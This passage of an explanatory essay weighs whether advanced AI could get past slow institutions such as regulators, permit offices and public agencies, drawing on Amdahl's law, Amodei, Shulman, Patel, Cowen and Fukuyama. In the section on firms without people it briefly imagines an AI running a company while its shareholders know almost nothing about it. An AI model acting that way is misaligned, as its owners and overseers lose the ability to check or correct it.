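# Whether AI could remove bureaucratic and institutional bottlenecks to progress

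## Why institutions are slow and what the dispute is about

A bottleneck is the step or input that limits the speed of a whole process, so improving anything else gains little. Institutional bottlenecks are delays caused by how organisations make decisions, rather than by a shortage of ideas, money or materials. For example, a drug waits for a regulator's approval, a power line waits for permits from each county it crosses, and a change in a company's prices waits for a meeting. Many people who expect artificial intelligence (AI) to speed up science and economic growth now think institutions are the main obstacle. They disagree about whether advanced AI could remove these bottlenecks and whether that would be desirable. Advanced AI here means AI that matches or exceeds skilled people at most work that a person can do through a computer.

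Both camps use the slogan "humans are the bottleneck", which causes some of the confusion. The slogan can be advice to take people out of a process because they are slow and machines can now do their part. Paul Cheek (2026) gives companies this advice in *‘No One Works Here’ urges firms to replace human bottlenecks*. He writes that when staff stop to schedule a meeting or build consensus, their hesitation "is not a safety feature; it is a bottleneck". The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy came to a similar view after months of tuning the training of a small language model by hand. An AI agent he left running overnight found improvements he had missed, according to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research*.

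The same slogan can also be a forecast that people will slow AI down. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked the economist Tyler Cowen in front of a conference audience to name the bottlenecks, Cowen answered, "Humans. Here they are." In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (2025), Cowen expects the large governmental and subsidised parts of the economy to adopt AI late and badly.

Both readings can be true, because they concern different people. Cheek has in mind decisions a company makes for itself, about prices, supply routes and customer queries, and he does not propose to automate every decision. Karpathy limits his advice to work with an objective measure of success. Cowen is thinking of regulators, voters, and parents who raised their children for another kind of world. Managers can't remove these people from the process, because they don't work for them. Dario Amodei, who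 heads the AI company Anthropic, is more hopeful than Cowen and expects intelligence to find ways around more and more of these outside obstacles over time. Judging between their views requires knowing what the slow institutions are doing and why.

### What bureaucracy is for

Bureaucracy, as social scientists use the word, is a way of organising work found in companies and churches as well as governments. The German sociologist Max Weber gave the standard account in the early twentieth century, in a text reprinted in *The Anthropology of the State*. In his account, written rules define each office's responsibilities. Higher offices supervise lower ones, and people can appeal a decision to the next level up. The office works from written files and keeps them. Its staff are salaried specialists who own neither their posts nor the money they handle. Weber was describing a model, and *Weberian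 Bureaucracy* (2021), an encyclopedia entry, traces the habit of using his name for any traditional office to his later readers.

Max Weber thought bureaucracy was the fastest form of administration. He was comparing it with administration by local notables, who ran public affairs in their spare time, and by boards, whose members had to reconcile their interests before they could act. He blamed the boards for friction and delay. He mentioned only in a parenthesis that bureaucracy itself can obstruct a sensible answer to an individual case.

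Bureaucratic procedure serves fairness, accountability and honesty as well as speed. An office that decides by rule and "without regard for persons" makes officials' relatives wait like everyone else, whereas older administrations ran on privileges and favours. Files let a superior or a court find out later why an application was refused. Fixed salaries and supervision keep officials from using the office as a source of private income. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, add stability to these aims. They count some of the civil service's slowness as a benefit, because a service that cannot change direction quickly keeps things running across elections and moderates a government that changes policy too sharply. This is a fair defence of slowness in general, but it does not justify any particular delay, such as a three-month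 passport backlog that does nothing for stability.

Rules never cover everything, so they leave officials some discretion, which is room to judge individual cases. For example, a school may excuse absences in "exceptional circumstances", and the head teacher has to decide whether a cousin's wedding abroad counts. A veto point is a person or body whose refusal is enough to stop a decision. If every owner in a block of flats must agree before the building gets a lift, each owner is a veto point, even one on the ground floor who has little use for a lift.

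The principal-agent problem arises when someone doing work for another person has different interests and knowledge from that person. A garage mechanic, for example, knows better than the owner what repairs a car needs, and earns more if it needs more of them. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech research centre at Columbia University, describes a case in the Chinese government. Senior officials could not see what went on in the provinces, so they rewarded provincial administrators for growth in recorded output, and the administrators learned to distort the statistics.

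### Four causes of delay

A file can stall in an institution for at least four different reasons, though the delays all look the same from outside. AI could affect each one differently.

Some of the waiting is physical. If a regulator wants to know how patients are doing a year after treatment, somebody has to follow them for a year. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which is otherwise bullish about the pace of AI, concedes that more intelligence cannot learn what a drug does over decades of use or hold elections sooner than a constitution dictates. These limits differ, because people can amend the rule that sets an election date but cannot change how long a slow side effect takes to appear. Statutory and biological waiting periods feel the same to an applicant, so it is worth asking which kind a long wait is. AI can help with the biological kind only indirectly, for instance by picking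 better drugs to test, so that fewer of the long waits end in failure.

Other delay comes from the work of reading, checking, drafting and passing on information, which today's AI systems already help with. The Knight essay is scornful of most grand claims about AI and government, but it accepts this one. The branches of the US armed forces use such different vocabularies that the Department of Defense runs a programme to standardise its terms, and language models translate well between such jargons. They can also bring together records scattered across field offices. The essay also warns, and this seems right, that two branches sometimes use different words because they do different things, and that a smooth translation can hide the difference until an operation goes wrong.

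Incentives cause delay even when officials have read everything they need to. An official who approves a harmful drug will have to answer for it, but one who takes two extra years to approve a good drug mostly will not, since the patients who would have benefited rarely learn that they lost anything. Schmitz and Bryson describe the bargain behind this, in which civil servants give up much of their freedom to act on their own convictions and in return carry little or no blame for decisions that follow the procedure. Another round of checks therefore does the official very little harm, however much it harms the applicant. AI summaries can help officials read faster, but they don't change these incentives.

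Institutions are also slow because people disagree about what should happen. The Knight essay takes two American examples from the political scientist Herbert Simon and his co-authors. The Work Projects Administration, a public employment agency of the 1930s, had to choose between spending that would revive the economy and spending that would immediately help the unemployed. The War Production Board had to weigh the needs of the war against those of civilians. The essay quotes the computer scientist Ben Recht, who says "you can't optimize a trade-off". Optimising requires a single measure of success, and the aims in each example share none. Somebody has to decide how much of one aim to give up for the other, and that choice is political.

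This argument is stronger than the usual complaints about current models because it would still hold if the models improved. But it leaves open how much of a given dispute is about aims. Neighbours who oppose a wind farm may care more about the view than the electricity, or they may be wrong about how loud the turbines are. Good information could settle the question of noise, but it won't settle how much the view is worth.

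Disagreement is also why a slow rule need not be a mistake. According to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Red Tape Literature in Public Administration* (2022), most empirical research on red tape starts from Barry Bozeman's definition of it as rules that remain in force and impose a burden but do nothing for their purpose. By that definition, a duty to consult the neighbours is not red tape if the consultation protects them, however long it takes. Repealing that duty would take away their protection, whereas repealing a useless rule would leave everyone as protected as before. But the builder and the neighbour will classify the same rule differently. Herbert Kaufman, in *Red Tape*, concedes nearly every common complaint about official burdens but points out that they also keep tainted food and shoddy products away from the public.

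### How much faster a process can get

How much AI can speed up an institution depends on how the time divides among these causes. A formula from computing makes this exact. In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl presented an argument about the limits of adding processors to a machine, and engineers now call the result Amdahl's law:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time that one can speed up, and s is the factor by which one speeds it up. If the original time is 1, the part that cannot go faster still takes 1 − p and the rest takes p/s, so the new time is (1 − p) + p/s. The overall speed-up is the old time divided by the new, or 1/((1 − p) + p/s). As s grows without limit, p/s approaches zero and the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − p). It cannot exceed that limit unless p increases.

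Take an invented building permit that needs 24 months, of which 6 are paperwork. Then p is 6/24, or 0.25.

| Speed of the paperwork | Total time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as fast | 21 months | 1.14 |
| Ten times as fast | 18.6 months | 1.29 |
| Infinitely fast | 18 months | 1.33 |

Almost all of the gain comes from the first increases in speed, so a perfect machine does hardly better than a good one. If paperwork instead took 18 of the 24 months, doing it instantly would make the whole permit process four times as fast. Much of the argument between optimists and sceptics is about the size of p.

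Now suppose that the other 18 months consist of a wildlife survey through four seasons (12 months), a wait while an officer looks for somebody senior to share the blame (3 months), and a hearing for the neighbours (3 months). Removing the wait and the hearing as well as the paperwork would bring the permit down to 12 months, a speed-up of 2. But that would require changing what the officer is afraid of and denying the neighbours their say. The formula treats those months like any others, although the neighbours would not see their hearing as just another delay.

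The law also makes assumptions that don't hold in real offices. It assumes that steps happen one after another. If the officer reads the file while the survey is still running, faster reading may save no time at all. Where files queue, faster reading can save more time than the hours worked would indicate, because it shortens the whole queue. A file that needs two days of reading may spend five months behind other files, so estimating p from hours worked would make it too small. The law also assumes a fixed amount of work, but a quicker office may attract more applications.

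Anthropic reports that it has run into Amdahl's law itself. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. Human review of the code then became a new bottleneck. The company now has an automated reviewer read proposed changes, and in a retrospective test it found that such reviews would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. These are a company's figures about its own product, but they show what a firm can do when it controls both the step that got faster and the step that comes next. A planning office cannot change the hearing as freely, because a law gives the neighbours a say.

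### Three roles for AI

The AI's job also matters. It can advise officials, decide individual cases, or set policy. In the building permit example, an adviser would summarise the file and draft a decision for the officer to sign. A system that decides cases would grant or refuse the permit itself. A system that sets policy would choose how many homes the valley should take and how heavily a bat roost should count against building them.

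AI that only gives advice mainly shortens information work. AI that decides cases could also end delays caused by cautious officers, since software has no career to protect, although somebody must still answer for a bad decision. Only AI that sets policy could end delays caused by disagreement about aims, and it would do so by choosing whose aims prevail, at which point speed is no longer the main issue. Some people expect AI to go that far. The Knight essay cites a press report that Dean Ball, the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, foresees "AI as governments" in place of AI in government.

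Scholars of public administration often classify AI systems a little differently, by whether they suggest, offload or supersede a human judgement. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) objects that these labels hide important differences between systems. A system that "suggests" might give an official a bare risk score or several paragraphs of text, and checking a score is very different from checking text.

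The roles also overlap in practice. When an agency writes its rules into software, discretion moves from the official at the counter to whoever writes the code. Rystrøm and colleagues imagine a program that refuses a benefit to anyone with more than six months of continuous unemployment. This seemingly neutral rule may exclude women who have been on maternity leave. In deciding cases, the program would also make a policy about mothers that no legislature had debated.

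## The case that AI can get round human institutions

People who think AI can get past slow institutions seldom set out the whole argument in one place, and they lean on different parts of it. Put together, it has three premises:

1. Many valuable things are technically possible, yet people do them years late or never.
2. What stops them is mostly human decisions, such as a regulator's refusal, a budget that stays too small or an old law that nobody gets round to repealing.
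3. AI could improve those decisions, supply the labour to carry them out, or replace the people who make them.

If all three are true, AI could release much of the progress that institutions now hold up.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, bluntly defends the second premise. Its *Breaking Bureaucracy with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) blames "policy sludge" for stalled building, trade and immigration in the United States, and proposes using AI to do the work of clearing it. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), accepts the first two premises for some technologies and adds an option to the third, that AI could change the science so that the obstructive decision matters less. In a July 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice and runs a podcast, the researcher Carl Shulman argues that AI could improve decisions. Patel,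 in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), imagines companies where AI has replaced everyone who makes decisions.

The argument has a gap, because people still have to approve the use of AI, and that decision often belongs to the institution causing the delay. An agency that takes two extra years to review a drug can take two extra years to review a software contract. Advocates each address this problem differently, and the strength of each case depends on how well it does so.

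### Cheaper reform with today's AI

Cato makes the most modest case, and the only one about systems that already existed when it was written. American environmental reviews can take six years, 11.3 million visa applications are waiting, and politicians show little will to fix either problem. Cato proposes making reform so easy that even a little political will can achieve a lot.

The best example for this case comes from San Francisco. The city worked with a Stanford University laboratory on an AI tool that searched the municipal code, nearly 16 million words, for reports that the law requires city staff to write. The search found 528, and the project selected 140 for elimination. Politicians would be very unlikely to pay people to search that much text for unnecessary reports, and the federal code is about six times as long.

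The tool removed only information work. Cato concedes that reform would still depend on human approval and political will, which is a much weaker claim than its headline. That requirement matters little for a memo that nobody reads, because nobody will fight to keep it. But environmental review has defenders, who would resist a repeal however easy it was to draft.

Cato also credits software that catches mistakes in applications with cutting the time to complete a residential permit in Honolulu by 70 per cent. If the software caused the whole drop, Amdahl's law implies that at least 70 per cent of the old wait was work or queuing that software could remove. In the invented building permit, paperwork made up only 25 per cent of the wait. Either Honolulu's applications had unusually many errors or something else changed as well.

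### Amodei's five limits

Amodei has much stronger systems in mind. His "powerful AI" is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, works alone for days or weeks on anything a person could do through a computer, and runs as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. He repeated the definition in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*, his essay on the risks of such AI.

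Amodei expects the effect of such a system to fall somewhere between solving everything within days and adding very little. To work out where, he borrows an idea from economics. The marginal return to labour is what one more worker adds while everything else stays the same, so an air force that has run out of planes gains little from another pilot. Amodei wants people to consider the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning how much faster or better a task gets when more intelligence goes into it and nothing else changes. Economists have taken up the phrase, and Benjamin Jones opens a 2026 paper with it.

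Where more intelligence brings low returns, something else must be the limit, and Amodei lists five candidates. One is the speed of the outside world, since cells grow at their own pace and many experiments can't start until the previous one has produced a result. Another is missing data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them, and being cleverer wouldn't solve that. A third is intrinsic complexity. In a chaotic system small errors compound, so if the error in a forecast doubles every day, measuring a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about ten days (ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024). A fourth is physical laws, such as the limit on the speed of light, which are the most absolute of the five.

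The remaining factor is "constraints from humans", which covers laws on clinical trials, people's attachment to their habits and the behaviour of governments. Amodei says that nuclear power, supersonic flight and even lifts work but have had far less effect than they could, because of regulation or misplaced fear.

His main claim is that these factors hold intelligence back badly at first, but over time it "increasingly routes around" them, though never around physical laws. He writes that an AI with the values its makers intended would not want to break laws or harm people, so it would have to use legitimate means. For clinical trials he suggests three: AI could help improve the trial system, help create new jurisdictions where trials involve less bureaucracy, or improve the science until trials become cheaper or less necessary.

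The scientific way round institutions is the most convincing, because it addresses why trials are long. Amodei criticizes trial bureaucracy, but he attributes much of the delay to drugs that barely work. A small benefit is hard to tell from chance, so the trial has to be huge. As a rule of thumb, the number of patients needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so a drug with three times the benefit needs about a ninth as many. AI that found better drugs would therefore shorten the time spent running trials. It would also make regulators less hesitant, because they run less risk in approving a drug that plainly works.

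Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* objects that trials teach researchers about the disease and how the drug acts on it, as well as confirming that the drug is safe and works. A better drug makes this confirmation easier, but researchers still have to collect the information that can only come from patients.

Amodei gives the new jurisdictions only half a sentence. Moving a trial abroad avoids a cautious regulator without changing what the regulator fears, and it avoids a disagreement about acceptable risk by finding people who already accept the risk. But some government has to create the jurisdiction, which is politically difficult. Patients who stay at home will also still need their own regulator to approve the drug before local pharmacies can sell it.

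Amodei forecasts that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. He bases this on a guess that roughly one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of all progress in the field, and that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. His evidence includes the gene-editing technique CRISPR. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system it comes from, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. This shows that a possible discovery can go unmade for decades, but it is little evidence that institutions cause such delays, because biologists simply hadn't had the idea. Amodei adds that promising work often waits years for other scientists' support, as the inventor of mRNA vaccines found, and that institutions cause part of the delay.

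He says he is less sure outside biology. Economies face human constraints and are themselves very complex, and corruption adds to the difficulty in poor countries. He imagines AI finance ministers repeating the success of East Asia's planners, but he doubts that any AI could plan a whole economy and thinks governments will not and should not hand over their economic policy to one. He calls his ideas for better courts and public services "somewhat vague" and sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy or peace.

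Amodei notes in passing that people complain about new technology but mostly adopt it when the choice is theirs alone, while the technologies that really get stuck, like nuclear power, tend to depend on collective political decisions. This counts against his own optimism, because permits, court rulings and public budgets are all collective decisions. Cowen raises much the same worry in his response to the essay, Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024). He expects slower progress than Amodei does because he considers human imperfections and legal constraints more binding. By 2026 Amodei himself was comparing political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello to another tree.

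### Shulman's pandemic advisers

Shulman addresses collective decisions directly. He supposes that politicians, officials and voters all have AI advisers that forecast better than any human expert and, just as importantly, that people can check for honesty. He acknowledges that this is a lot to suppose. If ChatGPT's advice on how to regulate OpenAI, the company that makes it, favoured OpenAI, people would have reason to doubt it. Shulman hopes that people will learn to test such systems, and that leaders will rely on ones their own allies have built or audited. He then works through the COVID-19 pandemic, asking what the advisers would have changed.

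Shulman begins years before the outbreak, when specialists already knew from the related diseases SARS and MERS that coronaviruses were dangerous. He puts the damage from COVID-19 at more than $10 trillion. If a pandemic on that scale had a 1 per cent chance of arriving in any given year (an illustrative figure), the expected loss would be $100 billion a year, which is about what he thinks prevention was worth. Part of that money could have paid for sensors and a global network to spot new diseases, but governments spent far less. Since specialists already knew of the danger, an AI adviser could have helped only by getting the people who set budgets to act on that knowledge.

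When the first patients appeared in Wuhan, local officials may have held back bad news because a panic could hurt their careers. AI advisers in Beijing could have read the muddled local reports and warned the leadership what an uncontrolled outbreak would do to the economy and the party's reputation. AI advisers in Wuhan could have told the local official what the country's interests required. Shulman argues that following advice everyone knows to be honest gives the official cover, so he no longer has to play the story down to protect himself. If this works, it removes a delay caused by incentives, though it is hard to know whether advice would really overcome officials' concern for their careers.

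While containment was still possible, advisers could have said whether contact tracing was good enough and how to fix it. In the United States, testing broke down. According to Shulman, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the national public-health agency, botched its own test and meanwhile kept others from testing. A trusted adviser would have shown the president how the spreading disease threatened his re-election and urged him to overrule the agency.

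Here the adviser gives the CDC's superior the confidence to use power he already has, rather than persuading the CDC itself. Other steps in the story work the same way, with advice to cancel a regulation or replace "person X with person Y". This works on an agency with a superior, but not on a court or a legislature that the president cannot command. It is also only as good as the superior's motives.

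Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that paid manufacturers to mass-produce vaccines before anyone knew whether they worked, was large by historical standards, but Shulman thinks that spending at least ten times as much would have been worth it. He says that European governments haggled over prices and lost $10 or $100 for every dollar they saved, though he gave these figures in conversation and didn't calculate them. He thinks governments were timid because of the same lopsided blame that makes officials slow to approve drugs. If the public could also see the AI's advice, officials would find it more embarrassing to ignore it than to follow it.

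The last big time saving is in testing. In a challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers to find out quickly whether the vaccine protects them, and Shulman believes that such trials could have brought vaccines months earlier. His adviser would have found in advance where the plan was likely to stall, such as in disputes over which version of the virus to give the volunteers, or when a commission waited until after the weekend to make a decision it could have made on Friday. Most of that is information work and coordination. But better forecasts won't persuade people who oppose challenge trials because they think it wrong to infect healthy volunteers.

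Shulman's account benefits from hindsight, since he chose decisions that most people now regret. He replies that people who understood vaccines well were more likely to believe at the time that development could go much faster, while others put too much weight on how slowly past trials had gone. An adviser who identified the better-informed opinion would have needed no more foresight than some people already had.

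His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, raised harder objections. Some social questions may be unanswerable without experiments that nobody can run, however clever the AI adviser is. People already believe many false things, and they might distrust an AI even if it had a perfect record. Politics is also about power. If AI advisers had existed when Donald Trump wanted a vaccine before the 2020 election, his opponents might well have asked theirs how to slow it down.

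Shulman replies that some people already forecast the supposedly unanswerable questions better than others, so forecasting them is a skill that AI could improve on. He also says that AI's advice doesn't need to convince everybody. Leaders want results because results keep them in power, and a leader with a reliable AI adviser can act on its advice while the public is still sceptical. He thinks leaders lack trustworthy people more than they lack goals. Trump, for example, could not understand every technical step of vaccine development or place a loyal expert at each one, but a president with AI could have as many loyal experts as he wanted.

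The reply about staff is stronger than the one about trust, because it doesn't require anyone to change their mind. A health minister with ten thousand competent assistants could follow every file in the ministry and ask why a file had stalled on the day it happened. But the assistants would need the legal right to see the files, and somebody would still have to give the orders.

On the question of power, Shulman argues that sabotaging the government's pandemic response helps the saboteurs politically only if the public blames the government for the result. Voters with good advisers could tell a natural disaster from a bad response to one, and see who had obstructed what. His argument doesn't require many such voters. If 5 per cent of voters switch from one party to the other, the gap between the parties moves by ten points, enough to decide any close election. The switch would change much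 less where one party always wins comfortably.

None of these replies deals with disagreement about aims. Shulman counts school closures among the decisions his advisers would have improved, but even with good estimates of the infections prevented and the learning lost, voters could disagree about whether the closures were worth it.

Shulman also describes how AI could make public understanding worse. People enjoy news that flatters their side, and some may ask their AI to protect their convictions from doubt. AI would also make propaganda easy to produce for causes that today can't find enough capable people to write it. He thinks AI will leave public understanding either much better or much worse than it is today, and his best guess is much better.

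### Firms without people

Where Shulman has AI give better advice to the humans in charge, Patel has AI replace them. His essay, written with help from the AI researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, assumes AI that can do basically anything a human can. He gives it only a 25 per cent chance of being roughly right.

The argument starts from the fact that AI can be copied. Companies today spend years finding and training good people, but a company with one excellent AI engineer could run a million copies of it, all with the same skill and judgement. It could also copy whole teams that work well together and put them on a thousand projects at once. Filling any post would cost only as much as the computing power.

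Patel expects management to change even more. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, cannot personally oversee 200,000 employees, so he relies on filtered reports and about 30,000 middle managers. An AI chief executive could put a copy of itself in each of those jobs. The copies could review every code change and answer every customer, then send what they learned to a central AI that Patel calls "mega-Sundar". They would exchange their internal numerical states directly instead of writing memos, and he thinks this would end nearly all misunderstanding.

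Inside such a firm, nobody would wait for information to move up the hierarchy, and no middle manager would delay a decision to protect a career. Patel claims that the principal-agent problem would also disappear inside the firm, because every worker would want what the leader wants. But Patel adds in a footnote that the problem would get worse between the firm and its shareholders, because the AI running the company would know everything about it and the owners would know almost nothing.

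Copying also has a drawback that Patel doesn't discuss. Two human managers who disagree sometimes catch a mistake, but a copied reviewer has the same blind spots as the copied engineer whose work it reviews. A firm could deliberately train its reviewers differently, but it would lose some of the unity that makes the design fast.

The firm's advantages are also limited to what it controls. Patel pictures mega-Sundar wondering how the Federal Trade Commission, the American competition regulator, would respond if Google bought eBay, and simulating three years of market dynamics to find out. Even if it predicted the regulator's answer perfectly, Google would still have to wait for the actual decision. The firm can also use profit as its single measure of success. A planning office has no such measure, and copying its best planner ten thousand times would not give it one.

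### Competition from AI-first organisations

A company that works this way would not need to persuade older companies to reform, because it could take their customers. This is the strongest answer to the question of who would let the AI in, since a rival without committees may make that decision for managers who keep theirs.

Patel explains why this could go further than ordinary competition. He quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who asks why one brilliant firm doesn't clone itself and take over every industry, and answers that firms are made of people, whom nobody can copy. An AI firm could copy its staff, habits and accumulated knowledge, so whatever worked in one market would spread to others. AI firms would probably also be bigger. In the economist Ronald Coase's theory, companies exist because hiring and bargaining afresh for every task on the open market would cost too much, and they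 can grow larger as coordinating inside them gets easier.

Patel does not go as far as predicting that a single firm will take over the economy. A company's plans drift away from reality unless something outside the company corrects them, and in a market that correction comes from profits and losses. So the process that is supposed to spread AI-run organisations depends on customers being free to leave.

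People can rarely switch from a slow public office to a faster one. A passport applicant has no rival agency to turn to, and a builder has to apply to the planners in the county where the land is. Governments do compete with each other, and Amodei's proposal for new jurisdictions relies on this, but such competition works best for things that can move, such as companies and clinical trials. Competition could therefore remove the delays in private bureaucracies but leave most of those in public ones.

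Progress might also come from fields where nobody needs permission to proceed. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI would more likely than not bring a century's worth of technological progress within a decade, partly because the overall pace depends on the average across fields, not on the slowest one. Even if medicine and high-energy physics stood still, fast enough progress in mathematics, computer science and similar fields could make up the total. This reasoning is sound for total progress, but it offers little to patients who need new drugs if medicine stands still.

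The same paper is much less optimistic about institutions. It predicts that superintelligent advisers would help significantly, but human brains and institutional schedules would still limit how quickly good decisions could be made. Meanwhile, the need for decisions would arise faster. As an illustration, the paper compresses the events of 1925 to 2025 into ten years. The Cuban missile crisis then lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that if they had had only a day to decide, they would probably have chosen a much riskier course.

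The paper recommends starting to reform bureaucracy before the acceleration begins, for example by removing rules that make it needlessly hard for governments to use advanced AI. Some of this work will help only if people do it early, because once events speed up, officials will have less time to change how their own offices run.

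## The case that institutions will set the pace of AI

Tyler Cowen agrees with the optimists about almost everything except the speed. He writes that none of his views rests on pessimism about AI models, and his view of the technology is roughly the average of what people in the field tell him. But he guesses that AI will add only half a percentage point a year to economic growth. When Patel asked why it wouldn't bring growth of 20 per cent or more, Cowen said he trusts AI researchers on what AI can do, and the people who study the spread of technology on how fast it will spread. He thinks AI researchers are "basically totally wrong" about the spread of technology.

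### Cowen's argument, link by link

Cowen starts from cost disease, which economists often explain with a string quartet. A quartet still takes four musicians as long to play as it did in Beethoven's day, while a factory worker now produces far more per hour. Factory wages rise with output, so orchestras have to pay musicians more or lose them. Concerts become more expensive relative to factory goods, and the sectors where productivity grows slowly take a growing share of spending.

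Suppose people spend $50 on factory goods and $50 on services. If factory goods fall to a tenth of their price and people buy twice as many, they spend $10 on them. Services rise from 50 to 83 per cent of all spending, even though people buy no more of them than before.

Cowen thinks much of the American economy already resembles the quartet. He guesses that government consumption makes up 18 per cent of the economy, health care almost 20 and education 6 or 7, and that adding non-profits brings the total to about half. He thinks these organisations won't vanish just because they use AI badly, and that replacing them would take about 30 years. He invites Patel to sit in on a committee at a mid-tier state university that is planning how to use AI in the curriculum. He predicts that the committee will produce a report that sounds like GPT-4, and that only the report will be on time.

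Patel objected that cost disease depends on a shortage of workers. A barber's wage rises because the barber could work elsewhere, but AI could give every barbershop a thousand times the staff. Cowen replied that the problem is more general. If production needs five inputs and one becomes abundant, the other four limit output more tightly, and more of the abundant one adds less. He lists energy, human stupidity, regulation, data and "institutional sluggishness" as possible bottlenecks in Marginal Revolution's *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off* (2025).

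This answers Patel, but it doesn't explain Cowen's figure of half a percentage point. If half the economy gained nothing from AI, the other half would need to grow only one point faster to add half a point to overall growth. If it grew ten points faster, overall growth would at first rise by five points. So Cowen also has to believe that AI will do rather little for the businesses that are free to use it.

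Cowen argues that if AI produces ten times as many good ideas for medicines but the Food and Drug Administration, the American regulator, approves drugs at the same rate as before, approvals will limit how many new drugs reach patients. He also mentions obstacles other than regulation, such as energy shortages and employees who hate AI. He is right about the number of drugs. But a regulator with ten times as many candidates could approve the same number of much better ones, so patients would gain something even if the agency never changed. Cowen himself expects some drugs to arrive in 10 years instead of 20.

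He also uses the O-ring model, which describes work where the worst performer sets the result for everyone. It is named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In basketball, for example, the other team can keep passing to whichever player your weakest defender is guarding. Suppose a project has ten steps that must all go right, and machines have a 95 per cent chance of success at each of nine steps while a person has a 70 per cent chance at the tenth. The project succeeds 44 per cent of the time. Perfect machines would raise that to 70 per cent, and after that only a more reliable person would help.

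Cowen expects people to become the worst performers soon, at least in settings where AI is expected to do well. He makes an exception for specialised calculations that need no human partner. This exception matters because, under the O-ring model, employers also have a strong reason to redesign work to remove the human partner. People would then slow AI down only where somebody insists on keeping them.

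Cowen adds that people with higher IQs earn only modestly more, which suggests to him that more intelligence doesn't raise output dramatically. This is weak evidence about advanced AI, because a wage reflects what one clever person adds to an organisation of ordinary people, whereas AI could let an organisation hire a million clever workers at once.

The last argument for this view comes from history. New technologies usually take longer to spread than even the most sophisticated observers expect, and electricity arguably took up to forty years. Cowen thinks AI will spread faster than electricity did. But he also points out that economic growth in North America has rarely been far from 2 per cent a year, for reasons he admits he can't fully explain, and that there was no sign in share prices or interest rates in early 2025 that investors expected a rapid transformation.

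The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the fullest version of this point in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption, when people and organisations change how they work. A new model can be ready in months, but they expect adoption to take decades because people and institutions change slowly. Similarly, the first factory owners to install electric motors gained little until they had rearranged their buildings and retrained their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity as a normal technology too, so the term does not imply that AI is unimportant.

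The electricity comparison is good evidence that a technology's use can lag far behind its capability. It is weaker as a forecast for AI, because electric motors could not plan the new factory. An AI that could do a manager's job could also work out how the company should reorganise around AI, though the company might not let it.

Cowen calls his estimate of half a percentage point of extra annual growth "very much a guess". He says it will transform the world over 30 or 40 years, though people won't notice much in any one year. But an economy that grows at 2.5 per cent a year instead of 2 is only about a fifth larger after 40 years than it would otherwise have been. That is a large gain, but it is hard to call it a transformed world unless much of the benefit, such as living to get a drug because it came ten years early, doesn't show up in the statistics.

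### Fukuyama's water system

Cowen told Patel that much of sub-Saharan Africa lacks reliable clean water, although the intelligence needed to supply it isn't scarce. In his October 2025 essay *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama describes a presentation in which an engineer at a leading AI company suggested that advanced AI would soon bring clean drinking water to struggling cities in the developing world. Fukuyama answers that everyone already knows what a good municipal water system looks like.

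Fukuyama lists the people who stand in the way of a new water system. Residents don't want to pay higher charges. Unionised workers at the water authority don't want to lose their jobs to automation, and business owners don't want anyone digging up the street outside their shops. The finance minister has other priorities and can't raise taxes. In many poor countries, armed water mafias also buy water where it is cheap and resell it at extortionate prices. Fukuyama writes that a superintelligent machine might understand all of this but would have "no way of overcoming" it.

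That last claim is too strong for some of his own examples. Cheaper construction would lower the charges and the amount the minister has to find. Better engineering might lay the pipes with less digging. A clever negotiator might find a settlement that pays the water workers enough to accept the change. AI could help with any of these, and each would make somebody's refusal less likely, though none would disarm a gang. Someone would also have to fund the compensation, and the people who stand to lose would have to believe that it will arrive.

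The example also shows why a plan that benefits a city overall can fail. Clean water helps millions of people a little, while the losses fall on a few groups that can each block the project. Overcoming one group's objection doesn't help if the next can still refuse. However, Fukuyama doesn't examine an actual city, and many cities have built good water systems despite similar opponents. His argument establishes that knowledge is not enough, but not how often better knowledge would get a project built.

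Fukuyama has two other reasons to doubt explosive growth, which are more physical than political. He thinks the planet lacks the resources for 10 per cent annual growth, and that no amount of intelligence can replace building something, watching it fail and building it again. If he is right, growth would be slower than the optimists expect even in a country with perfect institutions.

### The weak-link model

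Economists' formal model of the pattern that Cowen and Fukuyama describe goes back to a 2017 working paper by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, who treated AI as the latest stage of automation. They found that tasks that are hard to improve could hold down growth however fast the others improved. They also noted that growth could explode if AI automated the production of both goods and ideas.

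Charles Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, build on that paper. A weak link is a necessary input that improves slowly and so caps the output of all the inputs that improve fast. In their model, total output Y depends on the output of each task, Yᵢ:

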